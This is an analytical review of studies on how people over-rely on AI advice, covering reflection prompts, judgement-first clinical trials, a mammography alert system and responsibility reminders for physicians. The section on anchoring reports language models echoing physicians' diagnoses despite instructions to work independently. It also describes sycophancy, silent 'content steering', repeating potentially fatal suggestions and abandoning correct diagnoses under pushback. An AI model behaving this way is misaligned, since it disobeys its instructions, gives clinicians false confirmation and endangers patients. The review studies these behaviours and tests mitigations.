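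Some warnings work less well than the one given by the dog in the AI Watchdog experiment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which people classified patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI consistently gave wrong advice on one kind of pattern. In the first phase, participants who were warned of possible errors misclassified 32% of these patterns, and those who were not warned misclassified 35%. In the second phase, the gap widened to 15% against 24%. The general warning did little at first, and a general warning had also failed to protect the medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues. The dog's warning may have had a larger effect because it concerned a specific message and arrived before the decision. But the briefing in the AI Watchdog experiment worked almost as well as the dog, so the importance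 of timing is not settled.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI systems show users a plan before or alongside the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan would help people notice its mistakes. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans, and drafts based on them, for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

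Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered the questions for their condition, rated the work again and wrote feedback. From this feedback, the researchers measured over-reliance on the three faulty plans and under-reliance on the two sound ones. They compared four conditions:

- The assumptions question asked participants to pick a step and work out what the AI had assumed in proposing it. They could choose from a list of answers or write their own.
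- The what-if question asked them to identify the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A combined condition asked the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- The control group clicked a "Proceed" button.

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a statistically significant difference, but no condition differed significantly from the control group. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective at reducing over-reliance. It did rank first, but the results leave open whether it reduces over-reliance more than asking no question.

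Even the significant difference is less certain than it looks, because the test treated 285 judgements as independent when they came from 95 people who each judged three faulty plans. Someone who overlooks one error will probably overlook others, so these judgements provide less information than 285 independent ones would.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for participants' traits and for differences between tasks. In this model, the assumptions question was associated with less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question, although the unadjusted averages had been higher with the assumptions question. The model also reverses the difference between tasks, so that people appear more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones. Adjusting for participants' traits could hardly have caused that reversal, because every participant was meant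 to complete all five tasks.

The model may have counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. That would explain both contradictions, and the model's results would then support asking the assumptions question over asking no question. As published, the two analyses conflict, so it remains unclear whether the assumptions question helps.

Ghosh and colleagues state that users perceived the what-if question as more helpful than the assumptions question, but the helpfulness ratings of the two did not differ significantly. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions; six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. The mismatch between perceived and actual helpfulness is clearer for the two questions combined. Participants rated the combination significantly more helpful than either question alone, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Similarly,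 in O'Sullivan and Schofield's trial, doctors welcomed a checklist that did not improve their diagnoses.

People engaged with the questions, which changed what they looked at but did not reliably change whether they caught the error. Those in the assumptions condition examined more steps than the one required, and those in the what-if condition tended to choose steps central to the task. Several interviewees went back to source material they had skipped.

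### Explanations with a part left out

A less intrusive way to make users think is to explain only part of the AI's answer and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both, an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

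People accepted fewer incorrect AI suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. Partial explanations are at most a mild form of forced reflection, because a user can accept the suggestion without completing the explanation.

The success of full explanations seems to contradict the Harvard experiment, in which people who saw plain explanations still followed most of the AI's wrong advice. Five earlier studies with 731 participants in total, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, may explain the difference. In those studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A full explanation may let someone check a path or a spelling correction at a glance, but an explanation of a meal's carbohydrates leaves more to check because it relies on the AI having recognised every ingredient.

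*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* suggests that partial explanations could be valuable in medical diagnosis, but neither of its experiments tested this. The value of partial explanations would probably depend on what the doctor can verify. A doctor can quickly confirm that a patient takes a drug that interacts with a new prescription. But if the AI's reason is a faint shadow on a scan, the doctor still has to interpret the shadow, even if the explanation is complete.

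### Why forced reflection might fail

Prompts for reflection rest on the assumption that people will engage better with the AI's output if they reason independently, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. De Jong notes that the evidence for this varies between users. The experiments above suggest several ways the assumption could fail, most of which nobody has tested directly.

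Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that requiring a reply adds mental load. Writing may use up the attention needed to examine the chatbot's message, and a distracted person may rely on superficial cues, such as how warmly the message describes a hotel. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured neither load nor attention. In support, they cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task than when they came at a quieter moment.

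Ghosh and colleagues measured load by asking participants to rate their effort, frustration and other aspects of the work. Average ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants found the combined questions more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone. Over-reliance was worst with the what-if question, but its mental demand did not differ significantly from that of either of the others. Load therefore does not easily explain the results of that experiment. It could still plausibly explain the AI Watchdog results, because people there had to write a reply in almost every other exchange, and it could matter more in a busy clinic than in an unhurried online task.

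Another possibility is that people who have to give reasons find reasons for what they were already inclined to do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest this because the group with the required reply followed the chatbot's brand recommendations more than any other group and flagged none of them, even though the program had detected most of them. They did not test whether this difference was due to chance. The replies would be better evidence. If people were rationalising, many would defend the recommendation in their replies, and those who did would be especially likely to follow it.

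The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues may also have been rationalising. They usually gave up a correct answer once they judged that a source supported the AI's wrong one. But they may just as well have misread the source in good faith. Both would lead to the same decision, so we can't tell which happened by counting decisions.

Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation in these experiments than in difficult diagnoses. Participants could look up the hotels' prices and ratings, and those reviewing AI plans had the source documents. In the 2022 experiment on psychiatric emergencies, people made unbiased decisions without AI advice, so they did not need more knowledge to avoid the bias. The advice swayed clinicians as well as non-experts. Knowledge may still matter more when a doctor faces an unfamiliar disease.

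Small samples could explain some of the null results. An experiment would need nearly 80 people per group, instead of 30, to reliably detect a 9-point difference like the one between the two AI Watchdog warnings. Ghosh and colleagues had between 45 and 60 people per condition, and each person judged only three faulty plans. The experiment by Vejandla and colleagues is harder to dismiss as too small, since it had 373 participants, compared with 199 in the Harvard experiment. Its precision also depends on how many people encountered each prompt, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not report.

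Finally, a prompt can make people think about the wrong thing. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that looking for assumptions suits a written plan because each step contains some, while the what-if question requires people to imagine how a change would affect everything that follows. The what-if question also directs attention to the most important step in the plan, but two of the three planted errors were a missing step and irrelevant steps, so someone could answer it thoughtfully and still miss those errors. A medical prompt that asks why the AI's diagnosis might be right or wrong has the same weakness if the AI did not mention the correct diagnosis.

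## Deciding before or after the AI: a trial with 70 US physicians

In a judgement-first design, physicians work through the case before they see the AI's answer, so its suggestions don't limit what they consider. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with an AI, some answering before they saw its analysis and others after. AI raised scores in both groups, and overall scores did not differ significantly between them. But when the physician answered first, the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses, despite instructions to work independently.

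### From a plain chatbot to a fixed sequence

The trial grew out of a disappointing result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 25 physicians had ordinary access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, while another 25 used only conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested training physicians to write better prompts or building the prompts into the software.

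Everett and colleagues built them in. They kept the same cases and scoring, but gave GPT-4 standing instructions to follow a fixed sequence:

1. The physician pastes the written case into the system. In the physician-first group, physicians answer the case themselves beforehand, using conventional resources, and paste in their answers too.
2. The AI gives its own analysis, with five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps.
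3. The AI compares the two sets of diagnoses in a table that shows who proposed each one, where they agree and disagree, and what evidence supports or contradicts each.
4. The physician can question the AI and then submits a final answer. In the physician-first group, this means keeping or revising the original one.

Besides order, the two groups differed in how they got the table, which appeared automatically in the physician-first group but was optional in the AI-first group. The software also failed to produce the table in 10% of physician-first cases.

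### Design and scores

The participants were 39 residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 fully trained attending physicians. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. In one-hour online sessions, each completed as many as they could of six cases based on real patients. The researchers randomised sessions rather than individuals, so the groups were unequal in size. The 27 physicians who saw the AI's analysis first completed 108 cases, and the 43 who answered first completed 146.

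For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders did not know which group an answer came from, or whether a physician or the AI had written it. Fifteen of the 19 points were for the three diagnoses and their evidence, two were for the final diagnosis and two were for the next steps. A score of 82% therefore means 82% of the points, not that physicians diagnosed 82% of the patients correctly.

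| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, after consulting the AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate group working without AI, so the 75% baseline is the physician-first group's score before they consulted it. Their 7-point gain may include some improvement that a second look would have produced anyway. The AI-first group's 10-point gain is measured against the physician-first group's initial answers, which those physicians knew they could revise. Both gains may therefore overstate what the AI added.

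Everett and colleagues give three figures for the AI's score when working alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The first two also appear in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The 90% is probably the median, rounded up, and the 87% is the mean. The physicians' scores are means, so they should be compared with the 87%, which puts the AI 2 points ahead of the AI-first group instead of 5. Neither group of assisted physicians differed significantly from the AI alone, which was scored on only 30 answers.

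Physicians gained more from this system than from the plain chatbot in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues credit the tailored instructions, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but physicians in the new trial also had more experience with AI, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. No group in the new trial used a plain chatbot, so it is uncertain how much the instructions contributed.

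### The effect of order

The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the physician-first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to nearly 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Still, the interval makes it unlikely that answering first raises scores on these cases by more than about 2 points.

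Order made more difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. These parts are worth only 4 of the 19 marks, so the gap adds only about 2 percentage points to the overall score. It would matter more to patients than its effect on the score suggests, because physicians act on the diagnosis and next steps, not on the list of evidence. This finding is less secure than the main result because it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test treated each case as independent even though each physician completed about four.

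Physicians who answered first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case against 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in that group did not follow the instructions on every case. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant.

There are at least two possible reasons why seeing the AI first led to better diagnoses and next steps. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Or the AI may have added less once it had the physician's answers. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the physicians who answered first also showed the AI their answers.

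### How the AI anchored on the physician

The AI was instructed to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The researcher who ran the sessions noticed while reading transcripts that it did not seem to be doing this. The team then checked 29 physician-first cases to see whether the AI had repeated the physician's answers. For comparison, they took 29 analyses of the same two patients from the AI-first group, where the AI had not been given any physician's answers, and counted how often these matched physicians' answers by chance.

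| What the AI's analysis contained | Physician first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 52% | 24% |

The AI-first column shows how often a match occurred by coincidence. If the AI had worked independently in both groups, the two columns would have been similar. The check was unplanned and covered only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses is large, at 14 cases against one.

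The AI offered five diagnoses, so when it repeated three of the physician's, it had room for only two others. Repeating a diagnosis isn't necessarily a mistake, since the physician may have chosen well. But agreement between the two lists was no longer useful evidence, because the AI had partly copied the physician's list. A physician may still take the agreement as confirmation from a second opinion. In the physician-first group, 97% agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

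Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same effect on a larger scale. They took physicians' answers from the trial and ran each case 20 times with GPT-4o, a later version of the model. Its list included at least three of the physician's diagnoses 8% of the time when it received only the case. This rose to 79% when it also received the physician's answers, again despite an instruction to work independently.

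They then tested eight models on 61 published hospital cases, running several at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 21 versions. To imitate a physician who had missed the diagnosis, they deleted the correct diagnosis from an expert's list and replaced the expert's next steps with plausible but poor ones. On average, the AI then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when it worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model. At least with GPT-4o, a physician-first design is weakest when the physician is wrong and most needs an independent opinion.

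A clinician judged some of the poor next steps potentially fatal. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

### Sycophancy and silent copying

Everett and colleagues connect the repetition to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user whether or not the user is right. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model trained this way can learn to agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

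Lopez and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from what they call content steering, in which a model repeats the clinician's suggestions as if they were its own analysis. A physician can notice open agreement and discount it, but can't easily tell when the model has copied a suggestion without saying so. Content steering can occur even without a tendency to please, because a language model generates its answer from all the text it has received, and an instruction to disregard part of that text does not remove it.

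Lopez and colleagues also tested how the AI responded when a clinician disagreed with it. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one every time, but it also switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so its agreement is weak evidence that the clinician is right. Choosing a less compliant model can create a different problem. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled rarely accepted a wrong diagnosis (6% to 7%), but it accepted a correct one only 26% to 28% of the time.

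### Keeping the AI's analysis blind

The obvious remedy is to withhold the physician's answers from the AI until it has finished its own analysis. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an online demonstration based on the trial, does this with two requests to the model. The first contains only the case, and the second, sent after both the AI and the physician have produced their lists, asks the model to compare them. The demonstration shows that the design is easy to build, but not that physicians make better decisions with it.

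Everett and colleagues tested two combinations. In one, the physician answered unaided and the AI saw those answers before giving its analysis. In the other, the AI worked alone and the physician saw its analysis before answering. They did not test having both finish before seeing each other's answers, which would still let the physician answer first. That would be a fairer test of judgement-first design, since the AI would have as much to offer as it did in the AI-first group.

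Blinding the AI to the physician's input has a drawback if it also hides useful information. When Lopez and colleagues supplied an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, the AI included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain presumably came from copying the list. But in a real clinic, a physician also knows the examination findings and how the patient looked. Software could send these observations to the AI and withhold only the physician's diagnoses and plans.

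Nor does blinding help once the software combines the two opinions. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return at that point, however independent the first analyses were. They tried other protections that don't depend on order:

- They put a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's answers. GPT-5 without reasoning had included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time alone and 65.1% after a misleading list. The statement closed this gap without reducing the benefit of an expert's list.
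- They ran each case 20 times and kept only next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Averaged across all 21 versions, the share of potentially fatal steps that the AI repeated fell from 32% to 5%. The same filter kept about 73% of the helpful steps.

Both protections act on the AI and require nothing from the clinician. The statement of doubt was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, because GPT-5 still repeated many of them.

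### Whether answering first reduces over-reliance

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice or report how often physicians accepted wrong advice, so the trial didn't measure over-reliance directly. The closest evidence comes from the physician-first group, whose answers the researchers scored before and after they used the AI. Scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases 13.

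The 8% is a share of all cases, including those where the AI's advice was right. Since the AI scored well overall, wrong advice was probably uncommon, and the rate of harm when it did occur could be much higher. However, 11 of the 12 drops in score were by a single point, which may sometimes reflect a grader's judgement rather than a worse decision. The AI-first group gave no unaided answers, so we can't calculate an equivalent figure for them, and wrong advice could have misled them more often without anyone being able to tell.

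An experiment with skin images did include wrong advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 images each, with AI advice that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians answered before seeing the advice. Others saw it immediately, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. As in the trial by Everett and colleagues, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

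Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" physicians, who got at least one image right but none of those on which the AI was wrong. This group was generally larger when the AI's answer came first. The biggest increase, 19 percentage points, occurred when a language model explained the AI's answer. But the researchers divided the physicians among eight designs, with about 19 in each, so that increase represents three or four people.

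The count also overstates how often physicians deferred to the AI in both orders. Unaided, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so most would have missed the two or three images with wrong advice even if they had ignored the AI. A difference between the orders can still be informative because the images were equally hard in both, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that answering first protects physicians.

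### An earlier comparison with veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues had compared the two orders four years earlier in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists doing a task from their own jobs. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest or abdomen. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers.

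When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The gap was 11 points for findings that posed no urgent danger to the animal, but only 2 points for critical ones. Perhaps radiologists already examined the critical findings carefully, whatever the AI showed. If so, a prompt to judge first would mainly affect the less urgent findings, where errors matter less.

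Judging first weakened the influence of good and bad advice alike. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, the results were:

| Order | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI results shown immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist judged first | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, judging first prevented 4 errors for every 100 wrong AI results and caused 2 for every 100 right ones, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. At those rates, judging first would reduce total errors only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% when radiologists saw the AI's results immediately and 90% when they judged first.

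Those who judged first hardly used the AI, changing their minds on only 5% of the findings where it disagreed with them. They rated it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion after a disagreement with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. Many of these radiologists seem to have treated their first judgement as final, although a judgement-first design is meant to make people compare their opinion with the AI's.

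Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more willing to reconsider than the radiologists were, and either of two differences could explain why. The physicians' AI gave reasons and answered questions, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. The physicians also had more to gain from using the AI, because it scored much higher than they did unaided.

Having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's output can be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which used written consultations, found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent view before looking at its output. Some participants said this order protected the decision from bad AI advice. They were more confident of that protection than the evidence warrants, but a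 clinic might reasonably choose the order because patients prefer it.

### A second look at scans judged normal

Fogliato's radiologists had to review the AI's results on every image, including those where they already agreed with it. A German breast-screening system interrupts only when the radiologist has judged a scan normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues evaluated it in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either found them suspicious, a group of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

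The radiologist first reads the scan without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist calls a highly suspicious scan normal, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can accept or reject it. In this design, the radiologist judges first and is prompted after disagreeing with the AI. Researchers in China tested reminders of the physician's responsibility at the same point of disagreement.

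At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women. Their scans passed through the safety net as follows:

| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scans highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had judged them normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The group recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

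Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so they were not accepting them automatically. Accepting an alert was also fairly safe, because the group still had to agree before recalling anyone. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The alert appeared for fewer than one woman in a hundred, which limits lost time and the risk of alert fatigue.

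Radiologists rejected alerts for 1,156 women, and the study can't yet give a rate of under-reliance because we don't know how many of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI software and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women with the software. The 204 cancers found after an alert are about 0.8 per 1,000, enough to account for most of the difference in detection. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts, though the second reader might have caught some.

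Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, so the study was not randomised. Some used it mainly for scans that the AI had already labelled normal. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable examinations, and several checks supported the result. But no group saw the alerts before judging the scans, so the study doesn't show that the order contributed to the benefit.

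Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, either. Much of the increase was in very early cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer cancers appear between screenings. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports this rate for a Swedish randomised trial that used AI differently. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which established only that AI screening was no worse.

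The German software also had an AI-first feature. It labelled 59% of the examinations in the AI group "normal" in the radiologist's work list before anyone had read them. This could encourage the omission errors that the safety net is meant to prevent. The safety net can't help with these scans because the AI has not flagged them as suspicious. Among women whose scans the AI rated normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the comparison group, where the readers did not use the software.

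We would expect that gap if the label made radiologists less careful, but they recalled about the same share of these women with the software (1.2%) as without it (1.1%). The figures are based on only 45 cancers and aren't adjusted for how radiologists chose their software, so they justify closer study but not a firm conclusion.

The closest controlled test of showing advice only at disagreement comes from outside medicine. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They followed the AI less when its advice was shown only if it contradicted their answer. They kept 84% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, but also 41% of the wrong ones. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who always saw the advice.

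## Responsibility reminders when physician and AI disagree: a trial in China

When a physician and an AI give different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a natural time for a prompt. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested responsibility reminders at that point with licensed physicians in China. Physicians who got the reminders reached the correct final diagnosis in 71.7% of cases, compared with 59.2% for those who got no message about responsibility. Liu and Wu suggest that such reminders may reduce automation bias, but their results don't establish this, because the gain may have come from physicians accepting more correct advice.

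### Four messages about responsibility

Liu and Wu recruited physicians through Credamo, a Chinese online research platform, and randomly assigned them to four groups. They excluded nine people who failed attention checks, which left 96 physicians, 24 in each group. Most were between 21 and 40 years old, and 79% had used AI tools for at least six months. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from a question bank for China's medical licensing exam. Two clinical experts had assessed the difficulty of the cases, and the final set had five easy and five difficult cases.

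Every group followed the same steps for each case:

1. The physician made a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.
2. The system showed a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2025.
3. The physician rated their agreement with the AI and recorded whether the two diagnoses matched.
4. If they matched, the physician went on to the next case. If not, the system asked whether the physician wanted to revise the first diagnosis. Those who revised it rated their confidence again.

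All four groups, including the control group, therefore used a judgement-first design and had a chance to reconsider each disagreement. The difference was in what they read about responsibility. The three other groups saw a statement before the first case and further prompts during the cases. The protocol of the same name paraphrases the messages:

| Group | Message | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
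|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None about responsibility | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | The physician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Disagreement reminders | When the diagnoses differ, the physician should actively verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) |

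The reminders were associated with about one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = .004), and it would still be statistically significant, though barely, after a strict correction for all 12 comparisons that Liu and Wu made. But the groups were small, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percentage points. It could also differ for other cases, since everyone diagnosed the same ten. The lower accuracy in the equal-responsibility group could be due to chance (P = .07).

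It is uncertain which part of the reminder helped. Liu and Wu write that the groups differed only in how responsibility was assigned. But according to the protocol, the reminder group also saw how confident the AI was. That information alone could have helped physicians decide when to accept the AI's advice.

Liu and Wu argue that a prompt at the moment of conflict may work better than a statement made before the task. But the full-responsibility group also received prompts during the cases. Its message and the reminder both left the final decision to the physician, but only the reminder included a request for a check. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give one group the reminder on every case and another the same reminder only when the physician and AI disagree.

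Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026), in *From Confidence to Checking*, propose a related experiment on what clinicians do when they disagree with an AI. In their account, a clinician must first notice that a judgement may be wrong and then decide what to do about it. They want to test explanations and cognitive forcing functions, which they expect to act at different stages. Liu and Wu's reminder combines the two stages, because it flags a disagreement and prompts a check.

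### Registration and dates

Liu and Wu registered the trial in June 2026, after it had ended in January, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). Researchers normally register a trial before it begins, which makes it harder to choose the main outcomes after seeing the results.

Liu and Wu say they had not fully realised that an online simulation with physicians needed registration. They also say they filed their plan on AsPredicted, a website for research plans, before collecting data, but the protocol uses the wording "before formal analysis". This is a weaker assurance because researchers can see data before formally analysing them. The editor of the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* granted an exception to the usual registration rule because the risk of bias seemed low, but advised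 readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. ISRCTN lists the first enrolment as 1 December 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and before the ethics committee approved the trial on 27 December. The enrolment date may be a placeholder for the month. These discrepancies make it harder to confirm that the plan came first, though they do not show that anything was wrong with the results.

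### Where the extra correct diagnoses came from

A reminder shown when the physician and AI disagree could raise accuracy by reducing either over-reliance or under-reliance on the AI. To tell these apart, we need to know which cases the AI got right, but Liu and Wu do not report its accuracy on the ten cases.

Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, gave GPT-5.2 the written parts of the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same licensing exam, with 600 questions each. It answered 89.3% correctly in both years. In 2024, it got 93.0% of the easier questions and 82.7% of the harder ones right. For equal numbers of easier and harder questions, as in Liu and Wu's trial, a rough estimate is about 88% correct, or roughly one error in ten cases.

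Ten cases are too few for that average to be reliable. Even if GPT-5.2's exam scores carried over exactly, it would make two or more errors in about a third of such sets. Liu and Wu also adapted the questions into cases and may have classified difficulty differently from Wang and colleagues, who used ratings based on how often users of an exam-preparation app answered correctly.

If the AI was wrong on exactly one case, reminding physicians of their responsibility could have raised accuracy by at most 10 points by correcting their diagnoses of that case. The measured gain was 12.5 points, so unless chance inflated it, some of it would have come from cases where the AI was right.

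Those cases would also have left more room for improvement. If the AI was right on nine cases, physicians in the control group must have misdiagnosed at least a third of them even after the AI had shown them the right diagnosis. Anyone who accepted every AI diagnosis would have scored 90%, well above the reminder group's 71.7%. Under-reliance would have been the larger problem, as it was for the dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues.

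The physicians' behaviour also suggests greater acceptance of advice. Liu and Wu found that the reminder group endorsed the AI's reasoning and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did. A prompt that mainly reduced over-reliance would usually have the opposite effect, because physicians would keep more of their own correct answers. A reminder that made physicians more selective could both increase changes and reduce over-reliance, but the overall rate of changes can't show whether this happened.

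Liu and Wu also suggest that the reminders encourage more rigorous cross-checking, but the reminder group reported a lower mental load than the control group. Careful checking would normally take more effort than accepting a ready-made answer. Self-reported load is only indirect evidence of how much physicians checked, though, and the AI's confidence level may have made the decisions feel easier.

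According to the ISRCTN registry, the session lasted about ten minutes, including the final questionnaire, so physicians had less than a minute per case. In that time, a physician can reread a short case or notice an overlooked symptom, but has little chance to look anything up. Physicians in the US trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, although they also had to list evidence and next steps.

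The equal-responsibility group's results count against this explanation. This group also agreed with the AI and changed its diagnoses more often than the control group, and it did not differ significantly from the reminder group on either measure. If the AI's advice was nearly always right, following it more often should have raised accuracy in both groups, but the equal-responsibility group had the lowest accuracy of the four.

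That could be due to chance. The groups' initial accuracy did not differ significantly, but with 24 people in each, the equal-responsibility group could still have started somewhat lower. Or the AI may have been wrong more often than the exam results suggest, and the equal-responsibility group might have accepted bad advice that the reminder group rejected. In that case, the reminders would have reduced over-reliance, as Liu and Wu propose.

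Liu and Wu could test these explanations with data they already have. They collected the physician's first diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis and the final diagnosis for each case, so they could calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for each group. They would also need to report how many cases the AI got wrong, because if it made only one or two errors, even a large difference in over-reliance would be based on very few decisions.

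### The calibration scores

Liu and Wu's other main outcome was confidence calibration, or how closely physicians' confidence matched how often they were right. They report a large improvement with the reminders, but the scores do not fit their definition of calibration.

The researchers rescaled each confidence rating to run from 0 to 1 and counted a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The calibration score for a case is the absolute difference between the confidence rating and the diagnosis value, so lower is better. A physician who is completely confident scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong. The reminder group averaged 0.040, compared with 0.150 for the control group (P = .003).

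By this definition, physicians could average 0.040 only if they knew almost perfectly which of their diagnoses were wrong. The reminder group was wrong in 28.3% of cases. Even if these physicians had rated every correct diagnosis 7 out of 7, their ratings of wrong diagnoses could have averaged at most about 1.8 (0.040 / 0.283 = 0.14, or 1.8 on the original scale). They would have submitted more than a quarter of their final diagnoses while almost certain that those diagnoses were wrong, which is hard to believe because they had just seen an alternative and could have adopted it.

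A different calculation would give more plausible figures. Liu and Wu may have averaged each physician's confidence over the ten cases and subtracted the share of correct diagnoses. A positive score would then mean overconfidence. The spread of the scores also fits this explanation, because the reminder group's standard deviation (0.084) is twice its average, which is common for differences that can be positive or negative but unusual for absolute differences. If this is what they did, we can work out the average confidence of each group by adding its calibration score to its accuracy:

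| Group | Final accuracy | Reported calibration score | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 | 74% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 | 79% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 | 88% |
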